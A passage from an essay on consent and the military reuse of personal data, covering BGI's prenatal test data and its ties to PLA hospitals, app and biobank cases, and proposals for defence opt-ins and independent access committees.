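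Even if a donor had known about every planned study and agreed to all of them, the results would have revealed something about her neighbours, and she could not consent for them. The tribal council could at least speak for them, but it had authorised only the diabetes project.

Giving a council this role can stop a member from joining a study that she wants to support. That is easier to justify when the study is about the tribe itself than when a member joins a general drug trial. Research on sensitive subjects can still go ahead under this arrangement. For *Schizophrenia and psychotic symptoms in families of two American Indian tribes*, researchers interviewed 913 people with their informed consent and the approval of both tribal councils. Tribal staff and other members of the community reviewed the procedures first. In each tribe, more than 90% of the eligible people the researchers contacted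 completed the study, though the researchers had chosen families in which someone was willing to promote it.

### What BGI did with prenatal tests

BGI's prenatal test, sold as NIFTY, looks for Down's syndrome and other genetic conditions in a fetus. It uses a sample of the mother's blood, which contains DNA from the pregnancy as well as her own. The test reads about a tenth of the mother's genome, according to Reuters' *Chinese gene company using prenatal tests to harvest data*, which made the case public in July 2021. By then about 8.4 million women had taken the test, which was on sale in at least 52 countries. BGI told Baldwin and Needham, in *BGI prenatal gene test under scrutiny for Chinese military links*, that only 5 per cent of its tests were on women overseas, which would be roughly 420,000 women.

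BGI kept leftover blood and data and used them for research. In a study published in 2018, its researchers analysed 141,000 tests to link genes to traits such as height, track viruses, and compare the Han Chinese majority with minorities including Uyghurs and Tibetans. In another study, they reviewed 1.93 million tests and found 542 women with anomalies that could indicate cancer. Doctors separately diagnosed cancer in 41 of them, so such reuse may have medical value.

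Those 542 women included customers in Spain and Slovenia, and Reuters found their genetic data in the China National GeneBank, which BGI runs. This conflicts with a BGI statement, reported by the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that it kept data from overseas tests in Hong Kong and destroyed them after five years. BGI later said that nobody had used the women's data for other purposes.

The GeneBank may have had access to many more foreign records. In *Statement for the Record*, Yves Moreau (2026) describes photographs taken there in 2017 of a screen showing 1.99 million samples in a global NIFTY database and 1.77 million in a Chinese one. Moreau, a professor at the University of Leuven who studies the misuse of genetic data, thinks this strongly suggests that researchers in mainland China could use foreign women's DNA profiles. But the totals on the screen do not prove that anyone at the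 GeneBank could open the individual records.

### The link with military hospitals

Reuters found that BGI had published at least a dozen studies of the test with hospitals and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In 2011 the PLA General Hospital in Beijing began a trial of the test on 3,000 women in its clinic. BGI also published at least five studies with a military medical university in Chongqing, and the government funded the work as a "Military Medicine Innovation Project". In separate projects with these institutions, BGI studied hearing loss and the effects of high altitude, both of which affect soldiers.

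BGI rejects the claim that it developed the test with the military and says working with military hospitals is not the same thing. In a press release, BGI (2021) called suggestions that it had any motive other than better health "factually incorrect". Moreau also considers the claim exaggerated. He found PLA researchers on only 25 of 6,935 scientific articles involving BGI, and most of those 25 were ordinary medical research.

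The military hospitals did help develop the test, since clinical trials are part of developing a medical test. But most of their work was ordinary obstetrics, and Reuters' wording could give the impression that the army wanted the test for military purposes. Fierce Biotech's *BGI Genomics accused of partnering with Chinese military to harvest DNA data* went further, summarising Reuters as claiming that BGI shared data from millions of women around the world with military researchers. Reuters had documented joint studies, mainly of women tested in Chinese military clinics, and one BGI analysis that ran on a military supercomputer.

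### Weapons and surveillance

The most alarming claims were predictions. In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel, warned that BGI's large collection of genomic data could give China an economic and military advantage. Its advisers mentioned genetically enhanced soldiers and germs engineered to attack the American population or food supply, but none of the reporting describes such a project.

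| Concern | What the evidence shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Joint studies of the test with PLA hospitals | That the army used test data to improve weapons or soldiers |
| Storage in mainland China | Data from at least 500 women, some of them foreign | How many other foreign women's data went there |
| Access by security agencies | A privacy policy that allowed it | That any agency asked for the data |
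| Surveillance of minorities | Studies comparing Uyghurs with other groups, and DNA profiling in Xinjiang by a BGI subsidiary | That anyone used prenatal tests to track people |
| Military AI | Large-scale analysis of the test data | That anyone trained a military model on them |

Moreau confirmed the profiling in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, but did not find BGI among the main suppliers there. He has seen no substantial evidence that Chinese authorities collect foreigners' DNA for policing or mass surveillance.

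He still advises against using the test, because a copy of the data would be hard to detect and the Chinese state could put more pressure on BGI's managers than any foreign court could. He also argues that a genome should never count as anonymous, since it can identify a person by itself. This weakens BGI's assurance that it never has identifiable data. The 542 women were contacted for research, so somebody, perhaps the clinics, was also able to match their results to their names.

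### What governments did

Within weeks of the investigation, the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse began examining Eluthia, a laboratory that sold the test, Reuters reported. It then suspended Eluthia's transfers to BGI while it investigated. Eluthia's chief executive said doctors found the suspension excessive because patients had "expressly consented to the shipment to Hong Kong". The regulator evidently did not think this settled the matter. In Britain, a group of MPs and peers asked the Information Commissioner to investigate, according to Progress Educational Trust.

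US measures have mostly concerned Xinjiang and China's military. In 2020 the United States put two BGI subsidiaries on an economic blacklist over genetic analysis that it said furthered the repression of Uyghurs. Reuters (2020) reported that BGI denied providing technology for the surveillance of Uyghurs. The defence act for 2026 restricted certain Chinese biotechnology companies, which BGI Group (2025) criticised as a threat to competition. In June 2026 the Pentagon included BGI in its list of "Chinese military companies". BGI Group (2026) replied that it was privately owned and that neither the government nor the military controlled it, though Reuters had reported that the city of Shenzhen and a state investment company bought stakes in 2014.

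In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred goods from BGI and two affiliates unless importers could show that no forced labour was involved. Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026) reports that the department also alleged that the companies helped Xinjiang's government monitor minorities with data derived from genetic material. Tang (2026) reported in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* that BGI denied using forced labour and that China called the ban "political manipulation". The allegations are not evidence of what happened to the prenatal tests of Polish or Spanish women.

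### Why a national security clause is poor consent

Reuters found no evidence that BGI had broken its privacy agreements. The policy on the test's website allowed BGI to share data if it was "directly relevant to national security or national defense security" in China. BGI says it has never been asked to provide data for these purposes and has never done so. In its written policy, BGI had therefore told women more about possible defence use than Niantic told its players.

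This would have been hard for a woman to find out. In a Romanian version of the form, Synevo's *Consimțământ* (2020), she confirmed that she had read BGI's privacy policy, which counted as part of the form. She agreed separately to let BGI send her blood to Hong Kong. In another box, she could let BGI keep leftover material for research "to improve the genetic diagnosis and treatment", or refuse and still have the test.

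The form let a woman keep her blood out of medical research but offered no such choice about national security. If the policy it referred to contained the same clause as the website, she could not keep her data from the Chinese state. Yet the form ended with a statement that, for as long as the GDPR applied, she authorised the use of her data only as far as genetic testing required, so a careful reader could have concluded that defence use was impossible.

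Synevo's *Patient Test Information* (2020), apparently an older form, was worse because BGI would assume a woman had agreed to research if she left both boxes about it blank. The GDPR does not allow this.

The four women Reuters interviewed in Poland, Spain and Thailand had all signed forms allowing research but had not realised their genetic information could end up in mainland China. One of them, Emilia, a Polish office administrator, said she would have chosen a different test if she had known this and understood how much research BGI did. The clause might protect BGI in a dispute over whether it gave notice, but it does not show that Emilia agreed to defence use.

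Deleting the clause would not solve the problem. The later policy that Moreau quotes makes exceptions for "significant public interest" and for whatever the law provides, but does not mention defence. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the country's intelligence work, so the new wording may permit the same disclosures while leaving women less informed about them. A useful notice would mention that law on the form, before a woman gives blood.

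### People who never signed

Even a woman who understood all this could consent only for herself. Her sample also contains DNA from her future child, who may live for decades with whatever the data reveal. She also shares much of her genome with her parents and siblings, who were not asked to consent.

Other Chinese researchers later used data from BGI's comparison of ethnic groups to study how genetic differences in Uyghurs affected their response to drugs. This research could lead to better treatment, but knowledge about a group can also help a government that represses it. The consequences would extend to Uyghurs who had never had a prenatal test.

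The Havasupai had a tribal council that could authorise research, and the tribe could sue in its own name. Uyghurs have no comparable body that could refuse BGI without fear of the Chinese government. For them, the more practical protection would be for researchers and journals to decide whether a study needs ethnic labels and, if it does not, to keep those labels out of any data they release.

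## The cases compared: when consent to an app could cover military use

Most of the people in these cases had agreed to something, even if they only tapped a button. The cases differed in what the agreements disclosed, what was later transferred, and whether anyone checked the new use.

| Case | What people were told | Could they foresee military use? | What moved | Could they withdraw? | Who oversaw reuse |
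|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Go scans | Scans would help create new AR experiences | Hardly, in 2020 or 2021 | Positioning technology, under an agreement; the companies say no scans | They could stop scanning but not recall uploads | Niantic, then Niantic Spatial |
| X-Mode | Advertising and analytics, in its own apps; often less in others | No | Location records | X-Mode ignored some opt-outs, and buyers kept copies | X-Mode, until the FTC stepped in |
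| Premise | Buyers might include governments; no client named | Only as a vague possibility | Photographs and phone data | They could refuse tasks, but Premise had a broad licence to finished ones | Premise |
| Figure Eight and Appen | The task, but not the client | Rarely | Labels for training a model; language data | They could only refuse tasks | The companies and their clients |
| Flickr face datasets | Photographers chose a licence; people pictured heard nothing | No, for most people pictured | Photographs | Deleting a picture left existing copies | The datasets' publishers, with few checks |
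| OpenStreetMap | Anyone may use the map in any field | Yes, for those who read the terms | Map data | They could stop mapping, but copies remained | Nobody |
| Meta's Llama | Public posts train AI; no mention of defence | Only from November 2024, for those who followed the news | A model | Europeans could object to future training | Meta; courts and regulators examined only the training |
| UK Biobank | Health research in the public interest | Military medicine, perhaps | Health records; no known military use | Yes, except from finished research | An access committee |
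| Havasupai samples | Mainly diabetes research, though the form was wider | No known military use | Blood samples | Only after a lawsuit | A university ethics board |
| BGI prenatal tests | Research; a website policy mentioned national defence | Only for those who read the policy | Data for joint studies with military hospitals | A later form let them refuse research, but not disclosure to the state | BGI |

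No organisation combined clear notice of military use with independent oversight. OpenStreetMap told its volunteers that the map could be used in any field, but nobody reviews what users do with it. UK Biobank reviews every application, but its leaflet did not mention armed forces.

The Pokémon Go case also depends on which product is meant. Players' scans helped train Niantic's models, but Android Authority found nothing that directly links the scans to Vantor's own positioning work.

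### Can adults license whatever they like?

Some people would happily trade their data for a free game, even if an army might benefit. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, strongly criticizes consent in privacy law but accepts that respecting people includes letting them make unwise or ill-informed choices. If the law threw out every agreement that someone had not thought through, people could make few decisions for themselves.

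Contract law offers a second argument for holding people to the terms they accept. Scholars disagree about whether a contract depends on what a person had in mind or on what their conduct conveyed. Brian Bix, whom Solove cites, prefers to look at conduct, because commerce would become chaotic if courts had to ask what each party was thinking. On this view, a player who opted in and pressed "upload" has licensed the scan.

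But even a test based on conduct depends on what the conduct conveyed. Someone who films a statue for an in-game reward shows little more than a willingness to give the film to a games company. Solove mentions a study led by Nathan Good in which people who learned what they had agreed to online often regretted agreeing. If people regret a choice once they understand it, respect for their choices is a weak reason to enforce it.

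The argument from free choice works best for OpenStreetMap, where a volunteer could read one plain sentence about permitted uses and discuss it with others. Even there, the argument covers only what the volunteer owns, which does not include a passer-by's privacy or a village's safety.

### Must consent name the military use?

A separate question about military use lets people refuse it and still agree to other uses. William McGeveran, a law professor, argues that a little "friction" of this kind makes people think. US law once required customers' consent each time a company disclosed a video they had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed a single consent to cover everything a customer watched for two years. McGeveran warned that people would then disclose titles they would have kept private if asked about each one. Similarly, people who agree to a long list of mostly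 acceptable uses may overlook a military use they would have refused.

Solove replies that people get so many requests for consent that they click just to get rid of them, as they do with cookie banners. He also thinks asking people to opt in "emboldens organizations". A company with a record of everyone's click may use the data more aggressively than one that knows its permission is doubtful.

The problem of too many requests matters less here, since a question about armed forces would appear far less often than a cookie banner. The risk of emboldening companies is more serious, because a user who ticks "defence and security" while thinking of flood rescue gives the company a record it could cite when selling a targeting system.

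Specific consent is practical when the company already knows the client, as Google did when it sent images to Figure Eight. It is much harder to get for a general-purpose model that thousands of organisations will download, because the developer could not describe each use. The developer could still ask for consent to defence use as a category.

### Do consumer apps meet the conditions for broad consent?

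Broad consent relies on limits and oversight because nobody can list every future use. For someone who trusts the institution, broad consent may express their wishes better than repeated requests for permission. However, an oversight committee can approve a use that is safe, lawful and useful but that some contributors find abhorrent.

Defenders of broad consent in biobanks expect safe handling, a right to withdraw, independent review of new studies and, where feasible, continuing information. The consent must also have stated limits. Consumer apps meet some of these conditions.

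Of the cases compared, Niantic came closest to limiting how the data could be used. Its 2021 privacy policy tied scans to new AR experiences, but its 2025 terms extended the licence to other companies' products. A limit protects people very little if the company can change it whenever it likes. Premise's terms allow use "for any purpose".

If Niantic Spatial did keep its scans from Vantor, it controlled them better than UK Biobank controlled its downloaded records. X-Mode handled its data least safely of the three, because it sold the records themselves.

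Apps face much the same problem with withdrawal of consent as biobanks do. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, found no practical way to remove personal data from trained models without considerable economic cost and environmental harm. UK Biobank cannot undo finished research either, and it tells participants so. An app could meet the same standard by telling users, before they upload data, that training is hard to reverse.

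None of the apps had independent review. Niantic, Premise and X-Mode each decided for themselves which customers to accept. This failure is decisive because independent review is supposed to make up for the details that broad consent leaves out.

The companies behind the apps also did little to keep contributors informed. Premise treats its clients' names as a trade secret. Niantic Spatial and Vantor announced their partnership in a press release, which did not directly notify the people who made the scans.

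App developers could fix all of these problems without asking users to approve every use. But the developers of these apps asked for consent at least as open-ended as a biobank's, without the review that might justify such broad consent.

### Does the new use fit the setting?

Consent may be the wrong place to start. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech developed the theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five elements: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", which is the condition on which the information passes. Consent is one such condition, and others include confidentiality,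 sale and legal compulsion.

The elements show what changes when data from an app reach a defence user:

| Element | Location given to a prayer app | The same location sold to a military contractor | A model trained on game scans, supplied to a defence firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user | Possibly nobody |
| Sender | The user's phone | A data broker | A mapping company |
| Recipient | The app's publisher | A contractor | A defence firm |
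| Information | Where the user is | Where the user has been, over time | Trained parameters |
| Condition | To calculate prayer times | Payment | A commercial agreement |

Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms for sharing information, but accepts that a new flow of information can be justified. Her test considers whose interests the flow serves, how it affects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting. For example, a doctor may report an infectious disease without the patient's agreement because the report protects people's health. Selling a prayer app's data fails the test because it gives Muslims a reason to avoid an app that helps them pray.

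The last column shows a gap in the theory. If no personal information passes to the defence firm, the five elements may not identify anything wrong, even though the player objects. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as an element. She was increasingly persuaded, because a company can obtain another company's data by taking it over, even where the law restricts transfers between the two. Adding use would also cover a change from game to drone when the recordings never leave the server, but it would not protect a player whose scan contains no personal information.

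In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Mihailis Diamantis of the University of Iowa argues that contextual integrity would harm privacy if courts adopted it. Under the theory, he says, judges would have to weigh values such as efficiency, security and democracy with no ranking to guide them. The parties may also disagree about the setting. Supporters of the theory compare Google's search engine to a library, whereas Google might call its users consumers. Niantic could similarly claim that players had joined a mapping project, and some former Ingress players would agree.

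Diamantis also expects companies to win in the long run. They have more money than the people who sue them, and after a defeat they can adopt a slightly different practice. Any practice that survives in court may become the norm against which judges measure the next one.

This objection is especially strong for military use, because national security is a value courts might weigh heavily. But Diamantis offers no alternative and concedes that every other theory may be worse. The five elements are still a good way for a regulator or journalist to find out what has changed, even if the elements don't determine whether the change is acceptable.

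### What about the people on whom the data are used?

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that data law pays too much attention to the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data. Data also create "horizontal" relations between people who share some feature, and a company can use what it learns from one of them to act on another.

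In her example, Adam, a former gang member, posts pictures of his tattoos on a website for tattoo enthusiasts. He labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website and trains recognition software on the pictures, and police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to share his pictures and approves of the result, so giving him more control would not help Ben. LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* says the problem remains "even under gold standard consent, even for a wage".

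This theory fits military surveillance well. An agency could use the movements of consenting phone owners to learn what ordinary travel looks like, then treat other people's journeys as suspicious. The theory fits navigation less well, because a drone that steers by buildings does not put the person below into a group with Pokémon Go players. That person has an obvious interest in what the drone does, but not because of any features they share with the players.

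Viljoen wants democratic institutions to weigh everyone's interests, whereas current law relies on individual rights. This is difficult in war because voters in the army's own country could take part in the decision, but the people whom the army watches or attacks usually live elsewhere. A majority could also overrule a contributor who thinks it is wrong to help any army.

### Could the law make consent weaker?

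Solove would keep consent but let it authorise much less. He calls most privacy consent "murky", because it lies somewhere between real agreement and none. It should give an organisation only a limited permission, which depends on four duties:

- to obtain consent fairly, with stronger methods where the risk is higher
- to respect people's reasonable expectations
- to put their interests before its own
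- to avoid unreasonable risk to them or to society.

Solove gives AI training as one example. Under many privacy laws, a company can add a line about training to its notice, and many users will accept it. Solove would treat that acceptance as invalid if people could not reasonably have expected the use. The company would then need either their actual consent, which he says "will be quite difficult" to get, or a legal basis other than consent.

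X-Mode would breach the duty to meet users' reasonable expectations, and probably every other duty. Niantic's newer terms would not make it reasonable for players to expect their data to be used for drone navigation. Under the duty to avoid risk to society, a court could even consider the people below the drone, whom most privacy law does not cover. But judges would then have to decide whether a particular weapon makes society safer, a judgment governments usually make.

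Solove wants companies to feel that using such data is "like walking a minefield". That might deter careless reuse, but it gives an honest developer little guidance before signing a contract. Expectations can also shift. After the publicity in 2026, a company might argue that anyone who scans a statue should expect military customers. Solove could answer that reasonable expectations follow social norms, not what people have learned to tolerate. But Diamantis's worry applies here too, because norms can change after enough companies have ignored them.

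### Can the law authorise military use without consent?

The best argument for doing without consent comes from Viljoen's example about water. A company, Watercorp, records when each household drinks, cooks and washes, so it can raise prices at busy times and sell what it learns to insurers. A public authority, Waterorg, collects the same data to share water fairly in a drought that will hit the poorest districts hardest. If enough households refused, Waterorg's plans would become less accurate for everyone. Viljoen argues that the purpose and public control of the data distinguish the two cases, which individual consent cannot do.

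She does not extend the example to war, but defence has a similar structure. An army protects people whether or not they contribute, so each person has a reason to let others contribute instead. States already make pacifists pay taxes that fund the army, and some states conscript soldiers. Using a scan of a statue is a much smaller imposition than taxation or conscription.

This argument can justify a law, but Niantic Spatial was not acting under one. It made a commercial agreement, so its case is closer to Watercorp. A parliament that wanted citizens' scans for defence would have to say so publicly, set limits and let people challenge the decision. The GDPR allows for such a law, although the CJEU has set limits on bulk transfers to intelligence agencies.

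Legal authority is not enough by itself to justify military use of the data. China's intelligence law obliges organisations to help the state, but few people would say this settles whether data from a Polish woman's prenatal test may be used for Chinese defence. She has no vote in China and gets no protection from its army. A Dutch player has a stronger link to the US armed forces through NATO, but has no say over American law.

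### Is military use morally different?

People may object to a drug company profiting from their data, but helping to kill someone is more serious. Many countries that conscript soldiers exempt people with deep moral objections, even though one more soldier would rarely change a war. By the same reasoning, a player's objection deserves respect even if their scan had no measurable effect on the model.

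How close a contribution is to the use of force still matters. Someone who labelled buildings for Project Maven was closer to it than someone whose holiday photograph helped a general-purpose model recognise trees. If remote contributions counted as much as close ones, people could hardly pay taxes or make steel with a clear conscience.

People can also support military use for reasons of conscience. A Ukrainian who reports a drone may think it would be wrong not to, and van den Hoven approves of visual positioning if it helps Ukraine. A ban on all military reuse would override these people's wishes, just as unrestricted reuse overrides those of pacifists.

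The cases also differ in secrecy. UK Biobank can publish a summary of each approved project, but an army may have good reason to hide what it is building, and is likely to disclose less about more sensitive uses. Contributors cannot withdraw from a use they have never heard of, and outsiders cannot check whether a customer kept its promises.

Military uses also differ from one another. A navigation model can steer an ambulance or a missile, so its effects depend on what it guides. Surveillance may expose the contributors themselves, so their consent is especially important. In targeting, the people at greatest risk are usually strangers, and no contributor's consent can make an unlawful strike lawful. These uses can overlap, so a permission limited to "navigation" would need to state whether it covers guiding weapons.

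Evidence about attitudes to military use is indirect. De Vries and colleagues' biobank survey covered biological weapons only in combination with vaccines. Nissenbaum reports two large studies in which people judged short descriptions of how information might be used. Their answers depended on all five elements of the information flow, and they interpreted incomplete descriptions in different ways. A poll on whether people accept "military use" of their data would therefore be hard to interpret unless it specified the army, the purpose, and whether the army would receive the data or only a model.

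### A separate opt-in for defence use

When users upload a recording, the company behind an app could ask for permission to use it in products for armed forces, and separately for permission to train models for them with it. Each box would start unchecked, and users would get the same reward whether or not they agreed. Separate boxes for navigation, surveillance and targeting would give people more information, but most would probably not want to answer three questions to upload a recording of a statue.

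The company would have to act on the answers before training, because it cannot easily remove a recording from a finished model. It would need to build its defence model only from recordings whose makers had agreed, and the same would apply to any earlier model it starts from. Training two sets of models would probably be the main expense.

Losing the recordings of people who refuse may matter less than companies fear. Critics of purpose limitation have argued that big data must be "reused for different purposes over and over again" to reach its potential. But Biega and Finck cite studies of personalised search, translation and image recognition in which each addition of data improved performance less than the one before. They also warn that leaving data out can affect some groups of users more than others. A positioning system also needs images of each place, so if everyone in a town refused,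 the stored map would have a gap there, however good the model was.

A record of which users agreed to military use could endanger them in a country at war. The company could store each answer with the recording rather than the account, and it should not offer the choice where having the app might mark someone as a collaborator. The opt-in would also not help bystanders, who are never asked.

### Renewed consent after a sale or a change of customers

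Niantic had an obvious opportunity to ask players for consent again in 2025, when it sold its games and moved the scans to a separate company. A year later, even journalists disagreed about who held the scans. Parreno (2026), in *Niantic Spatial Explains Why They Did Not And Cannot Sell Pokemon Go*, wrote that Niantic Spatial had no rights to any Pokémon Go data, while DroneXL reported that it owned the old scans. A useful notice would have named the company that kept the scans and described its likely customers.

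Changes other than a sale could also trigger a notice, such as a first contract with an armed force or a move from navigation to targeting. Meta kept the same owner when it opened Llama to defence users, but it knew when it was changing its policy and could have told people then.

The rule would need to specify whether silence counts as agreement or refusal. If it counted as agreement, a company could gain permission from people who had deleted the app years ago. If it counted as refusal, the old recordings could be used only for their original purpose and would sell for less, which is fair because the seller never had permission for the wider use.

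Asking again also comes too late for models already trained on the recordings. If some people refused, the company could retrain those models without their recordings or keep them out of defence products. If it did neither, it would only be telling people about a use they could not stop.

### Independent access committees

A committee could review each proposed defence use, much as UK Biobank's committee reviews research applications. It would need authority over models as well as data, since a company could otherwise keep the recordings and sell models trained on them. Its members might include contributors, an expert in the law of war and somebody who can speak for people in the places where the product will operate. Unlike an opt-in, a committee can consider the interests of people who never used the app.

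The company should not be able to choose all the committee's members or dismiss them after an unwelcome decision. The chair of UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sat on the charity's own board, which gave critics a reason to doubt the committee's report on the data exposures. An app company has a stronger financial interest in the outcome, so a law or a binding term in its contract with users would have to protect the committee's independence.

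Secrecy limits what such a committee can do. Members with security clearance could examine a classified contract and publish only the general type of use. But they would depend on the army's description of that use, and they could not inspect a model after it had moved to a classified network. They could require the company to keep the model on its own servers, where it can cut off access, or to refuse any customer that will not explain the purpose, but an army at war may accept neither condition.

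A committee also cannot decide for a contributor whose conscience forbids a use that everyone else finds reasonable. The two designs therefore work better together. Contributors decide through the opt-in whether the company may use their recordings, and the committee decides which defence customers it may supply. For a small games company, running both might cost more than a defence contract would bring in. It could then turn down the contract and use the recordings only for the game.
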